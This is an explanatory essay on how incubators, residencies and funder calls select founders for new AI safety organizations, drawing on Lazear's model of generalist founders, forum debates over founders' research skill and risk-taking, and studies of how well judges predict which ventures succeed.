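# Identifying, selecting and matching founders for new AI safety organizations

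## How programs choose founders for AI safety organizations

AI safety organizations work to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, from the theft of powerful models to systems that act against their operators' wishes. Some do technical research, some test models for dangerous abilities, and others write policy or train newcomers. Most are nonprofits. A founder starts such an organization and is responsible for its direction, money and people. In 2026, several research centers, investors and grantmakers ran programs to find founders, support them while they worked out a plan, and in some cases introduce them to a co-founder.

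The case for these programs is that founders are scarce. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, writes in *About Project Tailwind* that aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while AI until recently had nothing comparable. It thinks the shortage of very able people is what holds the field back. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, says in its job notice *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) that there is more important work than organizations to do it, and more funding for ambitious projects than ever before.

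A program that accepts this case must judge people before there is an organization to judge. An applicant has a record in some other kind of job, and perhaps a plan or a partner. Investors in commercial startups begin with equally little information, but a few years later sales give them some idea of whether they chose well. A nonprofit has no sales. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for prospective founders warns them that they will lack "increasing revenue" as a signal, that even a company's revenue may not track its effect on safety, and that success in avoiding a catastrophe is nearly impossible to measure. These problems apply equally to whoever picks the founders.

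Programs can also see more easily when they have backed the wrong founder than when they have rejected the right one. If a founder they backed fails, they see the money spent and the project close. But someone they rejected who would have succeeded may take a job elsewhere and never start an organization, and the program won't find out.

### What a founder does in the first two years

A founder first has to choose a problem. They then need a theory of change, an account of how the organization's work would reduce the risk, in a field where experts disagree about basic assumptions. Coefficient Giving advises people to talk first to anyone already working on the problem. Some will conclude that an existing organization should do the work because it already has relationships and a reputation, and Coefficient Giving is willing to fund a new team there instead.

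Under Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, a first ("pre-seed") grant is $200,000 to $2 million and lasts 9 to 18 months, so a founder who starts on one will be raising money again within two years. The next step is a seed grant of $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months.

With grants of that size, a founder's work can quickly turn into management. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the smallest seed grant would pay for about five people for 18 months, and the largest for about 27 people for three years. Someone who was working alone on a planning grant may, within two years, be recruiting staff, setting their priorities, dealing with poor hires, and explaining the organization's work to funders and officials.

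The founder also has to stop work that is failing, which is harder without customers, whose refusal to buy would force the founder to consider stopping. Some programs make this decision part of their design. GovAI pays its entrepreneurs in residence for a year, encourages them to change direction along the way, and counts a deliberate decision not to launch as a proper result.

Research involves some of the work on this list. A senior researcher picks problems, abandons dead ends, applies for grants and often supervises people. The two roles differ mainly in responsibility. A researcher gets fairly regular feedback from results and colleagues, and can do excellent work on one question while somebody else handles payroll, recruitment and the next grant. A founder is responsible for whether the organization should be working on that question at all, and for other people's output and salaries.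 Fifty Years, an investment firm, runs a 13-week program called 5050 for people considering the move from research to a startup. Participants work through questions that include "Am I the right person to do it?"

### Types of program and the stage at which they select

Four kinds of program now recruit founders. An incubator helps people start an organization, often before they have a plan or a co-founder. An accelerator speeds up an existing organization. A residency provides workspace, advice and introductions for a fixed period, without a curriculum. A founder call is a funder's open invitation to propose new organizations, with funding but little or no accompanying program.

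Organizers use terms like "incubator" and "founder in residence" loosely. *Founder in Residence*, a planning note on Manifold Markets' Notion site, describes an incubator as a batch of 5 to 20 people who bring their own ideas, while the host of a founder in residence already has specific projects and wants someone to take them over. Coefficient Giving calls its Navigators program an incubator, although it supplies the problems. The stage at which a program selects founders is a better guide to how it chooses them than the program's name, because the stage determines what evidence the selectors have.

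Some programs accept founders who don't yet have an idea for an organization. Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* pays people for six months to two years to study a problem and develop a pitch. Its first cohort works on securing very powerful AI. The funder has published a list of problems that lack an owner, such as protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, or verifying that large computing jobs comply with the law. It hopes each participant will finish with a founding team and a project that can grow to $10 million or more. GovAI's position also starts before the idea is fixed, and comes with a 12-month salary and about $150,000 from partner funders for testing. Catalyze Impact, an incubator, accepts people without an idea, according to LessWrong's *AI safety and entrepreneurship*. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* doesn't require an idea either,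 but expects applicants to bring a potential co-founder.

The newest program is a two-week sprint in San Francisco, run by AI Safety Founders, for people who want to start an organization and still need a co-founder. In *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*, keesbrinkmans (2026) describes filling the sprint's 30 places in less than a week. He found recruiting and vetting participants the hardest part, which he had not expected.

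Some programs choose founders who have an idea but no team. Tailwind's pre-seed grants pay for developing an idea, building a team and checking the approach, and an individual can receive one without having set up a legal entity. Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit and venture capital firm, selects at about the same stage for the founding projects it mentors at MATS, a research training program. Fellows on these projects arrive with rough ideas and start building.

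Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses more than 25 organizations, designed its Founders Residency for people who have tested their plan and settled on what to build. Most arrive with a co-founder, and Constellation expects most teams to have funding already. It sends people who are still exploring to its Astra Fellowship, where a senior mentor helps them define a project. Its Generator Residency takes individual generalists for three months to build projects that serve the wider field.

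Seldon Lab, a San Francisco accelerator for AI security and assurance companies, also selects at this stage, but it considers commercial prospects as well. Tailwind gives seed and "scale" grants to founding teams that are ready to launch or to organizations with a strong record. Its scale grants can exceed $200 million.

### What five programs ask for

Constellation, Coefficient Giving and MATS publish criteria for the programs they run or host. The fullest account of Seldon's second batch is a machine-written listing, Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*, which is consistent with what Seldon Labs wrote when raising money for that batch. Halcyon's criteria come from MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*. They apply to product and organization-building fellows, so they may not describe everyone Halcyon backs.

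| Program | The person | The idea | The team | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation, Founders Residency, January 2027 | Self-directed, with a reason to be the one building this organization; no founding experience needed | A plan already tested with people who know the area | Three to six teams per cohort; solo founders on the same terms | Six months of desks, advice and introductions; no direct funding |
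| Coefficient Giving, Navigators, first cohort | Background in security, machine learning security or a related industry; handles ambiguity; explains plans clearly; founding or management experience a "nice to have" | Optional; the funder lists problems | Individuals or teams of up to three | Six months to two years of pay, plus research costs |
| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | Ambitious, fast, focused on impact; any one of several strengths, from technical skill to a record of spotting talent | A convincing theory of change; own ideas welcome | Individuals or teams at pre-seed; ability to build an excellent team | Grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million |
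| Effective Altruism Opportunities Board on Seldon, second batch | Highly technical, ideally from a leading AI company or expert in AI, cryptography, hardware or distributed systems | Critical infrastructure for AI safety and security | Five to ten teams; solo founders allowed, teams preferred | Up to $500,000 of investment and three months in San Francisco |
| MATS on Halcyon's founding projects | Technical skill, domain expertise, product experience, some grasp of business; open to changing course and to failure | Rough ideas and opinions; no refined pitch | Individual fellows who work well with others | Mentoring by two investors |

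Every program here wants people who act without being told what to do. Constellation asks for self-direction, Coefficient Giving wants Navigators who stay calm when they lack guidance, and Halcyon looks for "self starters". Each program also limits itself to work relevant to serious risks from AI or, in Halcyon's case, from AI and biology. The programs have few other criteria in common.

The programs differ most on whether a founder should bring an idea. Constellation requires a tested plan, while Navigators treats one as a bonus. Tailwind publishes a list of projects it would like to see, yet Coefficient Giving also expects the best founders to have strong views of their own about what to build. Coefficient Giving therefore treats the idea as something it can supply in one program and as a sign of the founder's quality in another.

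Both positions can be right because they serve different stages, but they imply that selectors are measuring different things. If founders usually change their plans, then the plan in an application is mainly a sample of how someone thinks, and a good thinker with a doomed plan deserves a place. Halcyon wants people who are open to changing course, which suggests this view. If the plan mostly survives, selectors should also judge the plan itself. Constellation's criteria combine the two by asking why these people should build this particular organization. This tests fit, so someone who would be an excellent founder of a different organization could fail it.

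The programs also differ in the experience they look for. Constellation does not require founders to have started an organization before. Tailwind lists many strengths, any one of which will interest the funder, including founding or scaling an organization, auditing, research depth and communication skills. Navigators requires knowledge of the field but treats leadership experience as optional because, it says, most people who work on catastrophic AI risk lack the security experience that these problems need. Halcyon says, in a self-description included in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, that it challenges "accomplished leaders", who sound more senior than the fellows it mentors at MATS.

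The disagreement about teams is milder. Constellation considers solo founders on equal terms, and Seldon prefers teams. Neither publishes evidence for its choice.

Programs also consider founders' motives, though only Tailwind makes motive an explicit test. It seeks "philanthropic founders", who care more about solving big problems than about large profits and will pursue social goods that markets do not provide. Tailwind can fund companies if the work has a charitable purpose. Seldon needs founders motivated by both social benefit and profit. In *Build the Future of AI Safety*, the application page for its 2025 pilot, Seldon told applicants that reviewers would weigh commercial viability and potential impact on safety. Seldon Labs listed several ways its second batch was most likely to fail, including strong candidates joining AI laboratories instead of founding organizations, and companies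 drifting away from safety-critical problems despite its advice and its work on their governance.

The programs do not publish weights for their selection criteria, and their procedures are short. Constellation asks applicants what they are building, why it matters, how they have tested it and why they want to do it in Berkeley. It takes references and invites strong applicants to one or two conversations with the program lead. Applications for the January cohort closed on November 15, 2026, and acceptances were due in early December. Tailwind invites promising candidates to submit a proposal covering their record, abilities and vision, then holds a short pitch meeting and aims to decide quickly. Especially strong candidates may go straight to the meeting. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions that have no direct link to catastrophic AI risk or that its systems flag as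 AI-generated, and it does not expect to reply to everyone. GovAI aims to reach a decision within six weeks of a first conversation.

None of these procedures mentions a work trial, a period of real or realistic work used to judge a candidate, but the early-stage programs may in effect run very long ones. Somebody who spends a year as a Navigator produces a plan, contacts and perhaps a team, and then faces Coefficient Giving's normal grant review with no promise of success. Similarly, the holder of a pre-seed grant can apply for seed money after three months if things go well. These programs can be rather loose in first choosing people because the decision to commit more money comes later and rests on seeing the person do part of the job. However, the process can take up to two years of someone's career. Programs that select teams with tested plans avoid most of that time by relying on trials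 that others have supported. Constellation notes that founders have often tested their plans through other programs or fellowships.

### Four terms for judging a selection method

To ask whether any of this picks the right people requires four terms from the study of personnel selection.

The base rate is the share of all candidates who would succeed if chosen. If a program backed all 100 of its applicants and 10 of them built organizations that were doing useful work five years later, the base rate would be 10 percent. For AI safety founders the figure is a guess, because no program backs everyone who applies.

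The selection ratio is the share of applicants whom a program accepts. GovAI reports nearly 20,000 applications a year for its fellowship, which trains people in AI policy and is separate from its position for founders. It accepts a little over 100, a selection ratio of roughly half a percent. A program that many people want to join can have a low ratio even if it can't tell which applicants deserve a place.

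That ability is called predictive validity, the correlation between a score given at selection and later performance. A validity of 0 means the score is useless for predicting performance, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Suppose a program's applicants average 60 points at interview, with a typical spread (standard deviation) of 10, and judges later rate every applicant's work on a scale with an average of 50 and the same spread. If the validity is 0.3, applicants who scored 70 at interview will later receive an average rating of 53. Their average rating would be 60 if the validity were 1, and 50, the average for all applicants, if it were 0.

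The calculation needs a measure of later performance, and a good one is hard to find for nonprofits. The measure programs most often have is money raised. In Founder Lodge's listing, Halcyon's founder credits Halcyon with helping to launch more than 20 organizations in two years and to raise over $300 million for them. Seldon Labs reports that the companies in its first batch raised more than $10 million in total. Investment in a company has at least some connection to expected sales, but a later grant to a nonprofit records another funder's opinion, which may be based on the same résumé and references. When the program and the later funder are the same institution, as they can be with Navigators, a high correlation may only show that the institution judged the same founders the same way twice.

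The money founders raise also depends on both how well a program chose them and how much it helped them, so an accelerator that picked well but helped little could have much the same record as one that picked at random and helped a great deal. When Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked on Seldon's fundraising page what difference the first batch had made, co-founder Esben Kran said Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment that would not otherwise have happened, and that one company, Workshop Labs, credited it with the success of its funding round. He said the program had changed companies' strategic direction less, because the founders held strong and mostly good opinions. His answer does not show how much of the $10 million these founders would have raised anyway.

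Range restriction is the weakening of a measured correlation when researchers can follow only the accepted candidates. For example, height matters enormously for success in basketball across the whole population, but it separates good professionals from ordinary ones much less, because nearly all professionals are tall. Suppose a score has a validity of 0.5 among all applicants, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve. If a program accepts the top tenth by that score and then checks how its founders did, it will find a correlation of about 0.23. The score is as predictive as before, but the correlation looks weaker because the program didn't admit the low scorers and so can't compare their performance.

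The effect grows when programs select from each other's graduates. A team that applies to Constellation may already have passed through a fellowship, a grant review and a round of references, so even the rejected applicants are an unusual group, and the qualities earlier selectors looked for will appear to matter less than they do. Small cohorts also make real correlations hard to detect. With six teams, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a residency that admits one such cohort every six months would need years to learn whether its interviews predict how teams perform.

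## Arguments about founding ability, research ability and management skill

Programs have too few founders to learn from, so they choose founders largely based on theories about what founding requires. In AI safety, the main dispute is about how good at research a founder has to be. Many candidates are researchers, and many of the organizations they might start would produce research. A strong publication record therefore looks like good evidence of founding ability, though one well-known economic model gives a reason to doubt that it is.

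### Lazear's model of specialists and founders

The Stanford economist Edward Lazear (2003), in *Entrepreneurship*, proposed that founders are generalists. A specialist can afford to be bad at most things, because an employer hires other people to do them. A founder has to bring together money, staff and ideas, and even one who hires experts must know enough about each field to tell a good applicant from a bad one. So a founder's weakest skill sets the limit. With two skills, x₁ and x₂, the model is:

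specialist's income = max(x₁, x₂)

founder's income = λ × min(x₁, x₂)

In Lazear's model, λ (lambda) is the market value of founding talent, which depends on the industry's technology and on how many founders the economy needs. A founder earns λ times their weaker skill, while an employee earns the value of their stronger skill. People start a business if it would earn them more than a job, which is possible only if λ is above 1. Lazear gives the example of two students who each scored 1200 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. He expects the student with 600 in both halves to be more likely to start a business than the one with 800 and 400.

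If λ is 2.5, someone who founds alone earns 2.5 times the lower of their research and management scores. A researcher who scores 9 in research and 3 in management would earn 7.5 as a founder, and so would a manager who scores 3 in research and 8 in management. Neither founds anything, because the researcher earns 9 in a research job and the manager earns 8 in a management job. Somebody who scores 6 in both skills would earn 6 as an employee, less than either of them, but 15 as a founder.

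The supply of founders depends on whether the same people tend to have all the necessary skills. Lazear expects many insurance agents but few artists to run their own businesses, because understanding insurance policies draws on abilities similar to those used in keeping accounts, and making art does not. He also shows that each additional independent skill a business needs generally reduces the number of people who will found one. An AI safety founder needs research judgment, management and fundraising skills, and often some understanding of public policy. If these abilities are largely independent, the field could have hundreds of excellent researchers but very few people able to found an organization alone.

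If the model is right, selectors should also judge potential founders by their lower score rather than their average. Averaging would rank a researcher who scores 9 for research and 3 for management level with someone who scores 6 for both. That researcher would become a better founder by improving at management, up to a score of 9, but not by improving at research. Coefficient Giving's Tailwind call considers people for any one of several strengths, which fits the model only if those people then find partners with the other strengths.

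Lazear tested the theory on about 5,000 alumni of Stanford's business school. Of the jobs people took after fewer than three earlier roles, 3 percent were as the founder of a business, compared with 29 percent of those taken after more than 16. But the number of earlier roles predicted who became a chief executive or other top manager about as well as it predicted who became a founder, so the finding may apply to people who run organizations in general.

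He learned much less about which founders do well. Among 234 alumni founders, neither the balance of their courses and grades nor the number of entrepreneurship classes they took predicted the highest income they reached. This was a weak test, because he measured how lopsided their studies were, not how good they were at their worst subject. Still, how well founders do is closer to what an incubator needs to know. Everyone who applies already wants to found something, so a trait that predicts only that wish does little to help the incubator choose among them.

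A varied career may not even indicate varied skills. Astebro and Thompson (2011), in *Entrepreneurs, Jacks of all trades or Hobos?*, considered a simpler explanation, that some people enjoy variety and so change their work often and start businesses. They surveyed 830 independent inventors and 300 members of the general population. Inventors who became entrepreneurs had more varied careers, but varied careers were associated with lower household income, which is hard to explain if variety built valuable skills.

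### Two founders who divide the work

Lazear's model has a single founder. If the researcher and the manager start an organization together and divide the work, they have 9 in research and 8 in management, so their minimum rises from 3 to 8. But they then have to spend time keeping each other informed and settling disagreements. If this lowers their minimum by one point, they earn 17.5 between them, just above the 17 they would earn in separate jobs. If it lowers their minimum by two points, they earn 15 between them, the same as a generalist with 6 in both skills would earn alone.

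Studies of real teams give different impressions of how much this drawback matters. IZA, a labor economics institute, describes an experiment with Dutch schoolchildren by Laura Rosendahl Huber, Randolph Sloof and Mirjam van Praag. Groups that mixed verbal and mathematical specialists reported much more internal conflict than groups of all-rounders. But D'Acunto, Tate and Yang found that American startups grew faster when their first employees came from more varied industries. This was mainly true in innovative industries and where coordination was easy.

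The gain from pairing also depends on the strict rule that only the weakest skill counts. Lazear calls this rule a convenience and says the intuition holds whenever a founder's skills complement each other. Under a less strict rule, which takes the square root of the product of the two scores, the researcher alone gets 5.2, the manager 4.9, the generalist 6 and the pair 8.5. Pairing still helps, but a founder with uneven skills does only slightly worse than a balanced one.

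A more serious problem is that the model assumes the scores are known. A manager who scores 3 in research may be unable to tell a partner who scores 9 from one who scores 5, and with the weaker partner the pair's minimum is 5. Lazear wanted founders to be generalists so that they could judge the people they hired, and judging a co-founder is just as difficult, with more at stake. A matching program might help by having somebody who understands research vouch for the partner. That won't help a year later, when the researcher wants to continue a project and the manager has to judge whether it is going well. Lazear expects λ to be low in industries where it is hard to monitor other people's work: "if you want it done, you'd better do it yourself." Much AI safety research seems hard to monitor.

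Nonprofits don't fit the model well either, because it explains people's choices by income. Cho and Orazem noted that economists had paid little attention to entrepreneurial ability in nonprofits. In a commercial economy, a shortage of founders raises λ until enough people come forward. Nonprofit founders receive salaries, grants and the esteem of colleagues, and nothing forces these up when founders are scarce.

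### Kidd's case that AI safety discourages founders

Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, argues that the rewards for founding are too low. Ryan Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, and a BlueDot Impact podcast episode, *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, covers his move from quantum physics to building up the field. He says that status, pay and access to good offices and advisers often favor researchers, so talented people choose research. He blames the field's academic origins, career advisers and podcasts that feature researchers, and grantmakers who have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations. He calls these claims "hot takes" and declares a conflict of interest, since he founded the kind of organization whose status he wants to raise.

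Kidd also argues that the people most alert to catastrophic risk from AI tend to be skeptical, risk-averse and interested in theory, while winning over investors, launching companies and getting early products out takes a different temperament. In Lazear's terms, this would make AI safety more like art than insurance.

The two arguments imply different recruiting strategies. If rewards are the problem, capable founders are already working in the field as researchers, and a program can attract them with money and status. If temperament is the problem, the field has few capable founders, and a program should instead look for people who have built things elsewhere and teach them about AI risk. Kidd would like to do both, but a program with ten places has to choose between these approaches.

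The evidence for either argument is anecdotal. A field-builder who replied to Kidd knew quite a few competent builders who had left AI safety, and attributed this partly to researchers' higher status. The head of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, wrote that he is more motivated to do novel intellectual work than would be best for Redwood, and that status pressures probably make his decisions worse. He still did not think it odd for a chief executive to think a lot about research when research is the product. A MATS mentor, called Neel by others in the discussion, thought founding already had fairly high status, at least for people who seem to have momentum.

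### Strategic judgment without a market

The most detailed objection came from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong. He agrees that many more people should start organizations, but thinks Kidd's reasons are weak. He argues that AI safety founders have no customers to correct them, so they need to understand the field's central problems well enough to notice for themselves when their work isn't helping. He thinks this understanding matters much more in AI safety than at Y Combinator, the startup accelerator. He would look for evidence of it in what people have published, or in long mentorship under someone who has shown it. He says the best organizations came from people who also wrote a lot and developed their view of the problems while running things. But he thinks even this isn't a great predictor, and he doesn't know what is.

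Habryka expects that if the field simply encourages young people to found things, many of them will build training environments for AI models, call this safety work, and sell the environments to the large AI companies. He guesses this would make matters worse. Kidd answered that he knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote it. Someone replied that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

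Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* applied the same reasoning to founders' motives. Nonprofits get their feedback from funders, AI companies and the prestige hierarchy of the San Francisco Bay Area, so a founder who mainly wants to lead a large organization will drift toward whatever those groups like. The commenter had more faith in people closer to "reluctant founders", researchers who build a team because they see work that needs doing and can't do it all themselves. They doubted that Kidd's proposals, which include podcasts and events for aspiring founders, would attract such people. If the commenter is right, eagerness to found an organization is a poor sign in an applicant, and programs should approach people who haven't applied.

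Kidd and one commenter had a similar disagreement about whether founders need to find their own ideas. The commenter argued that the reason to found an organization is that everyone else has overlooked a problem, and that people who gather ideas from incubators and funders will end up starting the fifth company that tests AI models. On this view, finding a neglected idea is a large part of the ability that a program should select for. Kidd replied that there are only three or four decent-sized testing organizations, with many models and dangers to cover, and that funders and founders have long lists of things they want built, so in his view a program can give an idea to a good founder.

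Kidd agrees that founders should develop their ideas thoroughly, but says they need not publish original research or write on forums to do so, though founders of research organizations should often lead papers. He wants founders to circulate a pitch or a theory of change for criticism. Public writing is useful to selectors because much of it predates the application and other people have already attacked its weak points. But relying on it favors people who enjoy writing and had time for it, and will miss someone with good judgment who spent the past decade running a company. Applicants may also start writing for selectors once they know selectors read it.

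Kidd and Habryka disagreed even about people they had both observed. Habryka thought the quality of the typical MATS participant had fallen over several cohorts, while Kidd said that mentors' ratings, coding test scores and job placements had all risen. They were judging different things. Habryka cares whether participants understand AI risk and strategy, and Kidd agreed that mentors increasingly look for people who carry out research well. A program that tells its interviewers to look for good judgment could therefore choose quite different founders depending on who does the interviewing. Habryka also offered to bet on how well several organizations that Halcyon Futures helped launch would turn out in five years, with a small panel of trusted outsiders to settle it. Such a panel would be a workable way to measure founders' success, if both sides could agree on its members.

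### Whether safety founders should take risks

A commenter whom Kidd addresses as Cleo objected to his wish for founders with more tolerance for risk. Cleo argues that AI safety founders should be averse to risk because the possible harm in their field is as unlimited as the possible good. Investors like bold founders because an investor can lose only the money they put in, while the possible gain is unlimited. If an investor puts $1 million into each of ten startups, nine fail and the tenth returns $30 million, the investor is $20 million ahead. Now suppose the ten are AI safety organizations. The successful one does $30 million worth of good, but one of the others does $30 million worth of harm, perhaps by speeding up the development of dangerous systems. The good and the harm cancel out, so the world is worse off by the $10 million spent.

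Cleo also mentions the unilateralist's curse. If ten people consider the same project and any of them could start it alone, the most optimistic one will go ahead even when the other nine correctly think it would be harmful. A program that selects for confidence and independence could make this more likely.

Kidd replied that most safety startups would find it hard to do significant harm, because so much effort across the economy already goes into making AI more capable. The exceptions he gave were a new frontier AI company, a toxic advocacy group, and perhaps the two companies that sell training environments. Another commenter gave an example from ordinary field-building, which these exceptions don't cover. They had helped MIRI, a research institute, recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020, and their most obvious effect on any participant was that one person later quit a job to work on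 AI capabilities at OpenAI. This is a single case, and the commenter guessed that the workshops did more good than harm overall.

A founder can take risks with their own career or with other people's safety, and Kidd and Cleo may want different amounts of each kind of risk-taking. Someone who would happily leave a secure job might be very careful about launching a project that could backfire. Selectors can assess the two separately, for instance by asking applicants how their project could do harm and what would make them stop. Founders may also be less restless than people assume. Lazear left attitudes to risk out of his model, but among Stanford alumni who had held the same number of roles, those who had stayed longer with each employer were more likely to start a business.

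### Doing research, judging it and hiring people who can

People in this debate move between saying that a founder must be able to do research, must be able to judge it, or need only hire people who can. Kidd and his critics agree more than it appears about organizations whose product is research, since he also thinks strong researchers should found those. They disagree mainly about field-building, advocacy and products, where he thinks founders may not need research skills and can learn much of the job by doing it.

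The usual evidence that founders must be able to do research is that people with strong research understanding built the most influential AI safety organizations, as one commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* observed. But if researchers have an advantage in status and funding, they will have founded most of the failures too. Suppose 40 researchers and 8 other people each start an organization, and a quarter of each group succeed. Researchers will then account for 10 of the 12 successes, even though their background made no difference. A fair comparison would count the failures and compare organizations with similar funding. It would also help to know what happens when a founder hands the research to someone else. Studies of academic founders and of companies that replace their founders offer some evidence. If AI takes over or assists with more of the work of running experiments, as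 Kidd expects, knowledge of strategy could become more valuable again.

Habryka's and Neel's objections better support the claim that founders must be able to judge research. Neel wrote that founders constantly have to decide what is best, often without clear feedback and with no mentor to defer to. He was happy for people without expertise in AI safety to team up with those who have it, but struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. When somebody asked about Apollo Research, which tests AI models, someone replied by naming its chief operating officer, who joined shortly after it began. Another commenter objected that his experience wasn't in AI safety, so people would have to agree on what counts as experience before they could test Neel's rule.

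Judging research may also be a different skill from doing it. Habryka says that most of the MATS mentors who he thinks do good research don't necessarily know what matters most for the field. Kidd notes that the leaders of large research nonprofits such as RAND have spent some time in research but usually not most of their careers, which suggests that they need to understand research more than excel at it. A program could test judgment by giving candidates old research proposals, hiding the results, and asking which ones they would have funded and why. Candidates with no publications could take the test too. The program could then check whether the scores predict how well the candidates' organizations do. Scoring the test would be hard because experts disagree about which past research proved valuable.

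To test whether founders need only hire well, one would compare organizations whose founders can't evaluate research but hired a strong research lead with similarly funded organizations run by researchers. Lazear's objection is that such founders don't know enough to choose the research lead. They could rely on references or a committee of experts. Kidd says MATS defers heavily to such a committee when it chooses mentors. A commenter named Jeremy called MATS the most impressively well-run organization they had encountered, but complained that it had replaced mentors who worked on the real problems with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, and that MATS had made a hard decision using the committee's advice and past participants' feedback. Jeremy didn't accept deference to a committee as an excuse, believing that most of the field has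 its research priorities wrong and that a committee drawn from it would share the mistake.

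## Studies of how well judges predict which ventures succeed

People who argue over what to look for in a founder assume that a good judge can recognize it. Economists have tested this assumption on commercial ventures by comparing judges' scores with how the ventures turned out years later, and the largest test had discouraging results.

### Judges who read business plans

*Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, by McKenzie and Sansone, describes Nigeria's YouWiN! contest, the world's largest business plan competition, which drew 23,844 applications in 2011. The organizers selected 6,000 applicants, offered them a four-day course and received 4,517 plans. Twenty judges with business experience scored the plans without meeting the applicants or learning their names. The average plan had 13,000 words plus spreadsheets, and judges typically spent 30 to 45 minutes on each, scoring it on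 ten criteria such as management skill, the market and the overall chance of success.

The organizers gave 1,200 applicants grants averaging almost $50,000. They chose 480 of the winners by score and the other 720 by lottery from the remaining semi-finalists. McKenzie and Sansone could therefore follow a large group of similar people who had not won, which a normal incubator can't do. They started with 2,506 firms and got results for about 85 percent of them three years later.

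Among the firms that did not win, those with higher scores had slightly worse survival, employment, sales and profits, though none of these relationships was statistically different from zero. Among the winners, scores predicted how many people a firm employed, but they explained only about 2 percent of the variation, a correlation of about 0.14. This relationship weakened when the economists accounted for the larger grants that high scorers had received. Both firm size and scores varied widely. A winning firm near the top of the size range had five times as many employees as one near the bottom, and scores ran from 2 to 91 out of 100.

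One of the ten marks, for "ability to manage", predicted all four outcomes among the non-winners but none among the winners, who are the more relevant group for a program that funds the people it selects. The mark for overall promise had no significant link with later success in either group.

McKenzie and Sansone also tested predictions made without judges. Simple statistical models, using a handful of survey answers that economists thought important, explained between 4 and 13 percent of the variation in employment, sales and profits among non-winners. Among winners, they explained 7 to 8 percent for employment and 2 percent for sales and profits. Machine learning with 566 possible predictors was no more accurate on average, and a reasoning test alone often predicted as well as either method, according to a World Bank blog post on the study. The best models identified about 20 percent of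 the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with the 10 percent expected from choosing a tenth of the firms at random.

Judges did better in Ghana, where Fafchamps and Woodruff (*Identifying Gazelles*, 2017) ran a competition to see who could spot fast-growing firms. Applicants wrote plans of six to eight pages and defended them before three or four judges. Fafchamps and Woodruff surveyed the applicants soon after they applied, and again one and two years after the competition. The judges' scores improved predictions of growth even after accounting for the owner's measured ability and other survey answers, although the survey answers explained more of the variation than the scores did.

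The Ghanaian models explained 14 percent of the variation in profits, 23 percent in sales and 46 percent in employment. But McKenzie and Sansone point out that the firms had been operating for nine years on average, and that the models could use their existing sales and profits. It is fairly easy to predict that a big firm will still be big in two years. A program choosing people who have not started anything yet has no sales or profit figures to base its predictions on.

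The two competitions differed in too many other ways to tell whether the Ghanaian judges did better because they met the applicants. Research on hiring interviews is a better guide to whether meeting applicants helps. The Ghanaian founders also learned what the judges thought of them, which could have affected how hard they worked or how others treated them.

### Judges who see ideas at an early stage

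Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, studied a setting where founders did not learn how the judges had rated them. This was MIT's Venture Mentoring Service, which gives free advice to people connected with the university, often before they have a team or a business plan, and turns almost nobody away. A staff member wrote a short, standardized summary of each idea, with little about the founder, and sent it to all active mentors. There were about 144 mentors on average, mostly experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Each decided independently whether to offer help, and usually about six did.

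The economists used the amount of interest mentors showed in an idea as the judges' score. The service initially assigned each venture two to four mentors regardless of how many had volunteered, so popular ideas did not get much more help than unpopular ones. Of the 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012, 22.4 percent eventually made regular sales of their intended product. An idea that attracted one standard deviation more interest than average was about 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so. This effect is small, equivalent to a validity of roughly 0.1, but it includes only what the mentors' interest added to a prediction based on facts such as the industry and whether the founder had filed for a patent or similar protection.

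The results differed greatly between industries. Among the 221 ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, the mentors' interest clearly predicted success, particularly for ideas that came from academic research or had intellectual property behind them. Among the 384 ventures in software, consumer websites and consumer products, it did not. The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 ventures and reports the same difference.

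A likely reason is that a page about a medical device includes much of the information that determines whether the device will work, while a page about an app doesn't show how well the team will build and sell it. AI safety has both kinds of project. Experts could probably learn a good deal from a written plan for tamper-resistant hardware, but they would learn less from a plan for a training program or an advocacy group, whose success depends more on the people running it.

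Scott and colleagues found that most of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry, and from those without doctorates. They do not conclude that expertise makes people worse judges, because each venture had few specialists to consult. They think the accuracy came from combining the opinions of a large and varied group. A program whose lead talks to each applicant once or twice, as Constellation's does, gets little of this benefit.

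*Identifying and boosting “Gazelles”* (González-Uribe and Reyes, 2021) studied a Colombian accelerator that offered training, advice and visibility but no cash. The accelerator assigned judges to applicants at random, and some judges were more generous than others, so equally promising founders could get different decisions depending on which judges they drew. Comparing these founders shows how much the accelerator helped, separately from how well it chose. Seldon's fundraising figures could not separate the two.

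González-Uribe and Reyes found that the accelerator helped innovative entrepreneurs reach their potential but did not turn poor ideas into fast-growing firms. This is more evidence about an accelerator's effects than about how accurately its judges forecast. It still matters for selection, because a program that could make any founder succeed would have little need to choose among applicants.

The MIT and Colombian studies are more encouraging than the Nigerian one, for different reasons. MIT's mentors saw ideas that nobody had seriously screened, and the study pooled the opinions of more than a hundred mentors. The Nigerian judges compared applicants who had already passed one round of screening and been offered the same course on business plans, which may have removed many of the visible differences between them. The Colombian result suggests that applicants differ in ways that affect how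 much a program can help them, even if judges can only partly see those differences.

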